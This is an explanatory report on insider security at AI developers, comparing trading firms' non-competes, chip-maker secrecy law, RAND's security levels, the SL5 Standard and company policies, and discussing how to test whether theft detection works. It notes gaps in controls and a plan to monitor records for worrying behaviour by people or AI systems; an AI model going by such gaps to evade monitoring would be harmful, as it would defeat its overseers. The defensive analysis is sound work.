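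Firms usually pay people during their non-competes, often with conditions. According to an older Business Insider report, the hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid 150% of salary during non-competes of three months to a year, but staff could collect all of their deferred pay only if they stayed out of work for three years.

The law generally supports these firms. In 2025 an arbitrator upheld a six-month non-compete against a trader who said his work had involved no confidential information (Bloomberg Law, *Element Wins Non-Compete Fight With Squarepoint-Bound Trader*, 2025). Citadel lobbied for a Florida law that allows non-competes of up to four years for well-paid staff (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Pushes Four-Year Non-Competes in Florida Lobbying Spree*, 2025). The law took effect in summer 2025.

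A trader can often do useful work during a non-compete. Engineers and quants have traditionally spent that time at technology companies, and eFinancialCareers reports that some people on Citadel non-competes could work at Google or Facebook while the fund still paid them. An AI researcher would have fewer choices, because most employers that want experience training very large models compete with the researcher's previous employer. Trading firms are one possibility, and in May 2025 the head of AI at Hudson River Trading publicly invited tired OpenAI and Anthropic researchers to get in touch.

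Algorithmic progress has historically halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, the power needed would fall to about 16% of its original level during a 21-month wait, so most of what an AI researcher knew would be out of date.

Long non-competes have also pushed up pay. Israel Englander, the founder of the hedge fund Millennium Management, blamed them for a "talent bubble", according to the Wagner Law Group (2024). A firm that hires someone on a long non-compete can also lose them before they start, and Hedgeweek reports that rivals increasingly outbid the new employer during the wait. In one case, a currency trader who had agreed to join Millennium went back to his old firm.

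### Secrecy inside trading firms

Some funds also compartmentalize their work. Millennium divides its traders into teams called pods, which run semi-independently and don't share their strategies with the rest of the firm. A trader who leaves can therefore take only one pod's ideas. Pods are practical because a single strategy can make money by itself, whereas an AI developer's methods have to be combined in its flagship model.

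These controls don't prevent every leak. In November 2026, the trading firm DRW accused a former employee of using key parts of its strategy to trade against it while still on its payroll (Perera (2026), *Trading Firm Says Ex-Worker Stole Prediction Market Strategy*). The same month, the investment firm Point72 claimed that an analyst had used its own AI tools to extract source code for a competitor (Steele (2026), *Investment Firm Says Analyst Used AI To Steal Source Code*). Both allegations are untested, and nobody knows how many thefts the controls prevent.

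### Jane Street v. Millennium

Jane Street, a New York trading firm, does not typically use non-competes. In its *Amended Complaint* (2024), the firm attributes part of its success to an open and collaborative culture, which it protects with confidentiality agreements and limits on access to sensitive strategies. It is therefore the trading firm that most resembles a Californian AI developer, and its 2024 lawsuit against Millennium shows what can happen when someone leaves such a company and remembers an idea from their work there.

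The lawsuit concerned a strategy for trading options in India. The team, which grew from five people to about 25, knew the strategy was valuable. According to the complaint, Douglas Schadewald, a senior trader, suggested removing its profits from the firm's internal records because such large numbers might attract attention. His colleague Daniel Spottiswood advised against sharing details internally or putting interns on related projects.

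In December 2023 Schadewald signed a new confidentiality agreement that covered even information held in his "mind or memory". He resigned six weeks later to join Millennium, and Spottiswood followed before the end of February. In March, Jane Street's profits from the strategy fell by more than half. Its broker twice paused processing its orders and told Jane Street that another firm had been trading in the same market. Jane Street sued in April.

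The traders replied that they had used their own experience rather than any secret and were "simply practicing their profession" (Bloomberg, 2024). They also argued that an order to stop using the strategy would work as a non-compete they had never signed, according to Seward & Kissel's *Employment Litigation Roundup* (2024). Judge Paul Engelmayer refused a temporary restraining order, and Jane Street dropped its request for an injunction.

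To continue its case, Jane Street had to describe its secret. The judge doubted that the firm had identified one and gave it until May 23 to be specific. He first let the firm share the details only with the court and outside lawyers, but later ordered it to give the two traders a fuller description.

Jane Street had more success in July, when Judge Engelmayer rejected Millennium's argument that a firm which chose not to use non-competes had given up its right to sue. He reasoned that an employer can let people work for a competitor without letting them take its secrets (Bloomberg, *Jane Street Knocks Out Some Millennium Defenses in Trade-Secrets Fight*, 2024). A New York ruling doesn't bind Californian courts, but the reasoning is good news for AI developers that can't use non-competes.

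The parties settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, and both traders stayed at Millennium, according to Claims Journal (2024). No court decided whether the strategy was a trade secret. Millennium had also argued that Jane Street suffered no harm, because its profits from trading in India reached a record after the two men left.

Part of the secret became public through the lawsuit itself. At a hearing in April, the defendants' lawyers accidentally revealed that the strategy involved Indian options (Bloomberg (2024)), and the case also revealed that the strategy had earned $1 billion in 2023. India's securities regulator began to examine Jane Street's trades after press reports about the case. In July 2025 it temporarily barred the firm from the market and impounded about $570 million, alleging manipulation, which Jane Street denied. An AI developer that sued over a training method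 would also have to describe the method and might attract questions about its own use of it.

Jane Street noticed the damage within weeks because two firms that trade on the same pattern compete for the same profit. An AI developer's accounts would show no such loss if a researcher took a method that makes training a fifth cheaper, because the developer would still save that fifth.

### Chip makers and Taiwanese law

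Chip manufacturing also depends on experience that nobody has fully written down. Engineers spend years adjusting hundreds of steps to particular machines until most of the chips on a wafer work. An engineer who leaves can remember many of those adjustments, but they are of little use without similar equipment and a factory that costs billions of dollars. The only possible buyers for this knowledge are therefore a few manufacturers and their suppliers.

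In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison for his part in leaking secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometer process. Chen had left TSMC, the world's leading contract chip maker, for Tokyo Electron, one of its equipment suppliers. In August 2023 he met a former colleague in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters, and the colleague opened a file about the process on his work laptop, according to Domino Theory. Three TSMC engineers received sentences of two to six years. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary NT$150 million ($4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years, Taiwan News reports.

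This was the first case against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act, according to the Taipei Times (2026), and the defendants could appeal. Since 2022 the act has protected a list of "national core key technologies", so prosecutors can treat the theft of a private company's manufacturing process as a threat to the state. Linwei Ding, by comparison, was sentenced to just under a year in the United States for stealing Google's AI secrets.

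The Taiwanese case took less than a year from charges to verdict. In 2019, American prosecutors charged Huawei with conspiring to steal trade secrets, and a jury convicted the company in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Huawei Verdict*. Huawei's case was much larger and involved a foreign company, so the cases aren't a fair comparison of the two legal systems. But even in Taiwan, legal action came long after the meeting at TSMC's headquarters.

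Taiwanese employers can also use non-competes of up to two years if they pay at least half the person's salary. Courts have sometimes restricted people even after their non-competes expired. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, joined Samsung after his had expired. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working there until the end of the year, to protect TSMC's secrets, but by then he had been at Samsung for about four years. A Californian court would almost certainly have refused to issue such an order.

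### What an AI developer has, could buy or would need from government

| What makes controls workable | US weapons laboratory | Trading firm in New York or Florida | Chip maker in Taiwan | AI developer in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold on leavers | Lifelong secrecy under criminal law | Non-competes, often a year or more | Non-competes of up to two years | Has trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements, and would need new law for more |
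| State backing | Government vets staff and decides what is secret | Ordinary courts and prosecutors | National security law covers listed technologies | Has ordinary courts and prosecutors, and would need government for clearances |
| Physical site | Guarded and fenced | Ordinary offices with restricted systems | Stolen know-how needs a factory | Could buy secure sites, which protect weights better than ideas |
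| Closed career path | A few laboratories under one clearance system | No | Partly, since few companies make advanced chips | No |
| Pay for waiting | Not needed | Common | Required for a valid non-compete | Could buy, but cannot enforce the wait |

Money is the easiest of these to supply. The company in the earlier example starts the year with 1,000 researchers and loses about 70. Paying each departing researcher 150% of a $300,000 salary to wait for a year would cost $31.5 million, about as much as 16 of the $2 million retention bonuses that OpenAI reportedly offered. Researchers would also want compensation for the equity they could be earning elsewhere, which might cost far more.

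In California, the developer would have to rely on researchers to agree to wait before joining a rival. It could not threaten to take back money they had already earned, as some hedge funds do. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the California Supreme Court refused to let a company cancel a retired employee's pension because he had joined a competitor. A developer could move its most sensitive work to Florida or London, where courts enforce such waits, but many researchers would rather join a rival in San Francisco than move.

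A developer can also buy the equivalent of much of what Groves built around Los Alamos, such as guarded buildings, exit searches and isolated computers, but it can't read its researchers' private mail or confine them to a remote site. Before OpenAI began restricting information to designated teams, it had much of the internal openness Oppenheimer wanted but few of the external controls he accepted in return. A developer that wants to keep open discussion should therefore strengthen its outer controls first, even though Fuchs and Hall got past much stronger ones.

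Only the government can provide clearances or make a training method a legal secret. If Congress copied the Atomic Energy Act, researchers would remain legally bound to secrecy at every new employer, a protection developers lack. But nuclear weapons had one customer and few civilian uses. A law that made training methods secret from the moment of invention would also apply to university laboratories, start-ups and anyone who publishes open models, and officials would have to decide which ordinary software improvements it covered. Taiwan's list of protected technologies is a more limited model, because it increases the penalties for theft without making independent discovery a crime.

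The closed career path is the hardest to reproduce. A weapons designer who leaves Los Alamos and wants to keep designing weapons has to work for another laboratory under the same rules. Frontier AI companies hire from one small pool of researchers, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes. In summer 2026 Lilian Weng announced she was leaving Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, and within days The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on self-improving AI systems. The government could put every such move under one set of rules by licensing the researchers or bringing the companies into a single program. Scientists accepted similar restrictions in 1943 because of a war, and many left soon after it ended.

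## Security programs designed for or adopted by AI developers

Since 2024, researchers and security specialists have written several security programs specifically for AI developers, and the largest developers have published their own commitments. Most of this work first focused on protecting model weights, and it still only partly covers the ideas researchers carry in their heads.

### RAND's five levels

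The usual standard for judging an AI developer's security is the set of five levels, SL1 to SL5, that Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level should stop a stronger class of attacker than the one below it, from amateurs at SL1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. They concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

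SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to cover insiders. RAND groups a disgruntled employee with a professional hacking syndicate because stopping either takes about the same investment. The employee has less skill and money than the syndicate but already has access. A developer at SL2 may therefore be well protected against ordinary hackers but have no defense expected to stop its own staff.

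Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes of attacker for their 2026 insight levels, which add measures to the weight levels. At ISL2, a developer trains everyone who has access to insights and gives them a safe way to report security problems, including abuses by colleagues. When someone leaves, the developer closes their accounts, takes back their devices, gets confirmation that they have returned or deleted company data, and reminds them what they must keep secret. It makes sense to require these steps early, since the experts thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee. But xAI says Xuechen Li signed such a confirmation after copying its files, so developers need monitoring as well as signed confirmations.

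Monitoring begins at ISL3, where the company screens new hires and introduces behavior analytics. Security staff also make random checks of people's workspaces, devices and handling of sensitive material. Researchers may not use their own computers for sensitive work, and they must clear their desks and whiteboards.

The rules at ISL4 extend to employees' private lives. Employees must accept the publication review, travel restrictions and exit searches mentioned earlier and report certain relationships, and they may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. ISL5 requires a government clearance or an equivalent check for access to particular insights, bans all remote work on insights, and may involve housing researchers on site.

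Suppose a researcher wants to present a paper in Singapore. At ISL2 she can go after some training on how spies approach people. At ISL3 she takes a company laptop and can't put sensitive files on a USB drive. At ISL4 the company reviews her paper and applies its travel rules, and she can't do sensitive work from the hotel; at ISL5 she probably doesn't go.

### Which older controls reappear

| Control | Who already uses it | Where RAND puts it for insights |
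|---|---|---|
| Exit briefing on continuing duties | Defense contractors | ISL2 |
| Need-to-know | Defense contractors | ISL2, informally |
| Marked documents and formal compartments | Defense contractors | ISL3 |
| Splitting a key among several people | Banks | ISL3, for cryptographic keys |
| Two-person control | Banks and defense contractors | ISL4, for highly sensitive insights |
| Mandatory leave and job rotation | Banks | ISL4 |
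| Prepublication review and exit searches | Intelligence agencies and defense contractors | ISL4 |
| Clearances | Defense contractors | ISL5, or an equivalent check |

Most of RAND's controls come from defense. None corresponds to Form U5 or the Section 19 hiring ban, because RAND covers only measures a developer can take inside its own organization.

Banks treat mandatory leave as routine, but RAND reserves it for developers that expect attacks by leading state-backed groups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend it partly because it limits how long anyone works unsupervised. It does little against a researcher who copies files and leaves, but it is well suited to catching an administrator who has to keep hiding unauthorized transfers of weights. Many administrators would take two weeks of vacation a year anyway, so a developer could sensibly make that leave mandatory for them long before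 reaching ISL4.

The known cases give a rough test of the levels. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's documents to a personal cloud account, and ISL3 includes data loss prevention and blocks copying sensitive files to cloud storage the company doesn't manage. The bug at OpenAI would have been harder to stop. ISL4 bans outside devices from secure research areas, but a company might not count an executive conference room as one.

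### What the experts agreed on, and what nobody has priced

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 and about the need for compartments. Apart from soundproofing and similar measures, they disagreed mostly about rules that would slow research or change a company's culture, and about whether protecting a particular company's secrets justified those effects.

In the RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a company operates, but they don't estimate how much money or research time any level would require. Only one of the 20 experts specialized in AI research, so the judgments about lost productivity came mostly from people who would impose the rules rather than do research under them.

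Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also do not rank the measures within a level. A developer that can implement only half of ISL3 has to decide whether new-hire screening matters more than random checks. The levels are benchmarks rather than a certification scheme, so a company that claims to have reached one is relying on its own assessment.

Some security measures take so long to put in place that developers cannot wait until the threat is obvious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that may need ISL3 or higher within several years to start now on secure buildings, personnel programs and supplier checks. This advice is awkward for a company that doubts it will ever need these measures, because it must pay for the preparation either way.

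### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers, has tried to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the requirements that take years to prepare. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the preliminary draft of March 2026, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

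The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the most capable models and critical systems. Everyone signs a nondisclosure agreement and accepts monitoring. From SenL-3, employees must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and people who know them. SenL-5 is for people with custody of the model weights, who also accept restrictions after they leave the company.

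Employees at all five levels fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The company repeats its checks every 18 months for SenL-1 and every 13 months for SenL-5. A developer with 5,000 employees, all on the 18-month schedule, would recheck about 3,300 people a year, or 13 every working day. These checks are more frequent than the US government's, which traditionally reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances about every five years, but they don't give the company access to the government's intelligence records.

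Thiergart and colleagues accept this limit. They call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a security clearance and compensate for weak vetting with two-person control. Any operation on the protected weights requires two people, at least one of them at SenL-5, so a spy who passed the vetting would still need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

The draft limits its strictest technical rules to a small area so that research can continue. The weights are kept in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only tested, digitally signed code. A physical limit on outbound bandwidth should slow any theft even if the other defenses fail. Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI systems can use a larger network with no internet connection to try out code that has not had full human review.

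The six-person team from the earlier example could probably test its training trick on this larger network, because a small test model would not need SL5 protection. Work on the flagship model would be harder because the draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave. An engineer who saw the error jump could not type a command to inspect the data. She would have to write a diagnostic program, have it tested and signed, and then run it. If each round took a day and the team needed ten rounds, finding the fault would take two working weeks.

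These rules would hinder some safety research more than product work. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need direct access to its weights, so they would have to work under the rules all the time. A product team that needs only the model's answers could avoid them.

The rules on buildings may burden developers more than the rules on code. Under the March draft, every computer on the larger network also has to be inside a "red zone", a shielded area with no windows where possible and no wireless devices. People at SenL-5 may enter without an escort, everyone else needs an escort from SenL-5, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. If one escort could watch four researchers, a group of 200 would need 50 of the company's most trusted people as escorts. The alternative is to put all 200 through the deepest vetting, although most would never handle the weights.

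The June 4 revision of the SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening* (2026) ties vetting to unescorted access to the weight enclaves, which would exempt many researchers if the task force changed the rules on red zones to match. Developers can either rely on government investigators, which gives the strongest assurance but may need new law, or run the five-level scheme themselves. The task force describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research.

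The standard is weak at protecting ideas. Thiergart and colleagues count AI research among the assets to protect, but the sensitivity levels depend on access to models and critical systems. The standard could therefore assign a fairly low level to a researcher who knows the best training methods, as could Just Security's proposal for vetting by access.

Several legal questions are also open. Thiergart and colleagues don't know how a company should screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. In California, the restrictions on former SenL-5 staff would have to avoid amounting to a non-compete.

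No developer appears to have put the whole standard into practice. According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers. A mock data center can show whether doors, encryption and approval procedures work, but not whether vetting would identify a spy. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would work on personnel security as well as hardware, software and buildings.

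### Anthropic's narrower promise about insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company was concerned that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, and Anthropic's report on it describes more than 100 controls.

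Two of Anthropic's security controls closely resemble controls discussed earlier. A second person must approve access to the model weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. This limit slows the theft of weights but not of ideas.

About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders ASL-3 was supposed to stop. The policy already excluded employees working for a state that specifically targeted the company. The new version also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic still promised controls against most insider risk.

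Anthropic considered the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, objected that nobody outside the company knew what fraction of employees the change covered. If "systems that process model weights" included every system on which staff work with a model directly, the fraction could be high. He also objected that the company had lowered the requirement just before having to meet it.

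The change narrowed Anthropic's claim but did not remove any control. An administrator with access to the weights still needs a second person's approval, even though ASL-3 no longer covers theft by that administrator. But the standard is less reassuring because it now excludes the people best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. It dropped its earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and put many of its plans in a public roadmap of nonbinding goals. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by people or AI systems. These records could help investigators notice someone collecting pieces of several projects. However, keeping them in one database would also make it an attractive target, since it would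 describe most of what the company wants to keep secret.

### Google's security levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework directly uses RAND's security levels for model weights. The September 2025 version recommends a security level when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help people with few resources carry out a mass-casualty attack with a chemical or biological weapon, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of a research team.

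RAND's security levels cover insiders only from SL3 up, so the security recommended for the weapons-related model would not, by RAND's definition, be enough to stop an employee who wanted to steal it. The recommended levels are minimums, and Google may well protect its weights better. The framework also makes no comparable recommendation for securing training methods that exist apart from the weights.

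Google presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption may depend on what other developers do. This makes some sense, because if three companies have equally dangerous models and one leaves its weights exposed, a thief will steal from that one, and the other two companies' spending on security will not have stopped the thief from getting the capability. But if every company waits for the others, none will pay for the security. The argument is also weaker for insights, because a company that protects a better training method keeps its lead whatever its rivals do.

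### Training staff to recognize spies

Staff training covers conversations, which these technical commitments leave out. A Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, carried by Mint and based largely on unnamed sources, describes one of the scenarios OpenAI uses to train employees. In it, a stranger who is secretly a spy regularly comes to a San Francisco playground with a child, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work during small talk.

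OpenAI also tells its staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else. It warns them about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and attempts at seduction. In another training story, spies send a woman with Champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he turns her away, they send a different woman, and then a young man. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, according to Mint.

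Some of this advice takes almost no effort to follow. An employee who leaves a company sweatshirt at home is harder to identify in a café, and a clean whiteboard reveals no information. Advice about strangers is harder to apply, because most parents who ask what someone does for a living are only being friendly. Reporting repeated or oddly specific questions is useful because a security team may notice that the same person has approached four employees, each of whom thought nothing of it.

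Training also helps only people who want to keep secrets. A US court sentenced Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, to 42 months in prison for spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about the kingdom's critics in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He would have learned little from training on the dangers of bribery.

Nobody has published evidence on whether the AI developers' courses change behavior. The closest good evidence comes from an eight-month randomized trial of phishing training with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025). Trained employees fell for simulated phishing emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees may remember a vivid story about a playground better than a web page about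 phishing, but this result is a reason to test the developers' courses before relying on them.

### Published, reported and tested

| Developer | What it has stated publicly | What the press has reported | What outsiders have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Second-person approval for access to weights, a limit on outbound data, controls against most insider risk | Warnings to staff about spies, recruitment from the intelligence community | The 2025 policy called for outside audits and expert attacks, but detailed results do not appear to be public |
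| Google DeepMind | Recommended weight-security levels for dangerous models | Warnings to staff about spies | No detailed public test of its insider controls appears to exist |
| OpenAI | Strict access controls on separate repositories for much of its most sensitive work | "Tenting" of projects, staff training | Hacktron AI says it took over employee accounts and reached internal code in July 2026 |

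The last column has the least evidence, and its one clear result, from Hacktron, is bad. Hacktron's researchers were outsiders, but controlling employees' accounts gave them much the same access as an insider. Their success shows what those accounts could reach in July 2026, but not whether OpenAI would have noticed an employee copying the same code over several months. OpenAI says it has since reduced the risk.

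A test with embarrassing results for OpenAI has been reported publicly. There is no comparable public report for Anthropic or Google, which may mean that they are more secure, that nobody has tried as hard, or that anyone who succeeded did not disclose it.

### How anyone could tell whether a program works

A security team that has found no thefts this year may be doing very well or very badly. Suppose there was a 30% chance that an insider would steal an important secret during the year, and that the company's controls catch one theft in five. If the year passes without an alert, the chance that a theft happened falls only to

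0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%.

If the controls catch nine thefts in ten, the same year without a detected theft lowers the probability that one occurred to about 4%. The company therefore has to know how reliably its controls catch thefts before it can be reassured by a lack of detections.

An arrest is just as hard to interpret. "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," Randy Watt, whose firm carries out security assessments, told the Journal after the arrest at OpenAI. He may be right, but one arrest can't support that number, because it could happen at a company that catches every spy or at one that catches one in seven.

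Staged thefts give better evidence. A developer could ask a few trusted employees to try to copy marked files without telling the security team when or how. If the team caught all 20 attempts, it could still be missing up to 14% of such thefts, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer would need 59 attempts without a miss to bring that figure below 5%. The result would also apply only to the methods the testers used, so a team that was good at spotting large uploads might still not notice someone photographing a screen.

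How quickly a developer detects theft matters, as well as how often. Google took about a year and a half to learn of Ding's first uploads, while xAI says it found Li's copying after 17 days. A developer that caught staged thefts within an hour might be able to stop a real transfer of weights before it finished. An hour would usually be too late to stop the theft of a memo, although quick detection would help with a court order.

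A company can also estimate how many incidents it misses by comparing two detection methods. Suppose data loss prevention software flags 20 cases in which staff moved sensitive files to the wrong place, and a manual audit finds 15, five of which the software had flagged. The software caught a third of the audit's cases, so if it caught about the same share overall, the real total is probably closer to 60 than to 20. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate assumes that the two methods work independently and that all cases are equally easy to find. Spies try to hide from both methods, so the estimate is more reliable for careless employees than for hostile ones.

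Testing what employees reveal in conversation is more delicate. A developer could hire people to pose as recruiters or friendly academics, and record what employees tell them and who reports the approach. If it trained half the staff first, it could compare the two halves to see whether the training worked. But researchers who learned that a friendly conversation at a conference had been a test might trust their employer less, and some would leave. The developer could limit the damage by announcing the tests in general terms and never using the results against individuals.

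RAND's ISL4 includes canary traps, in which a company gives different people slightly different false details and waits to see which version leaks. A canary trap can catch someone who talks to a journalist, because the newspaper prints the detail. It would not reveal whether a former employee has described a training method to new colleagues, because a rival would use the method internally, where the original developer can't see it. The false details also have to be harmless, or they will mislead the company's own researchers.

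Outside checks would make any of these results more believable. Under the SL5 draft, a developer's own chief security officer or a site manager would certify that its facilities met the standard, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance. Defense contractors also certify themselves, but government officials inspect them. In a separate study, RAND researchers examined seven US security compliance regimes, including nuclear, chemical and health care rules, to find models that could suit AI. They warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out.

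Six developers have agreed under the White House accord to hire auditors, who could do some of this work if their contracts cover insiders. An auditor could publish how many thefts its testers staged, how many the developer caught and how quickly, without describing any weakness a spy could use.
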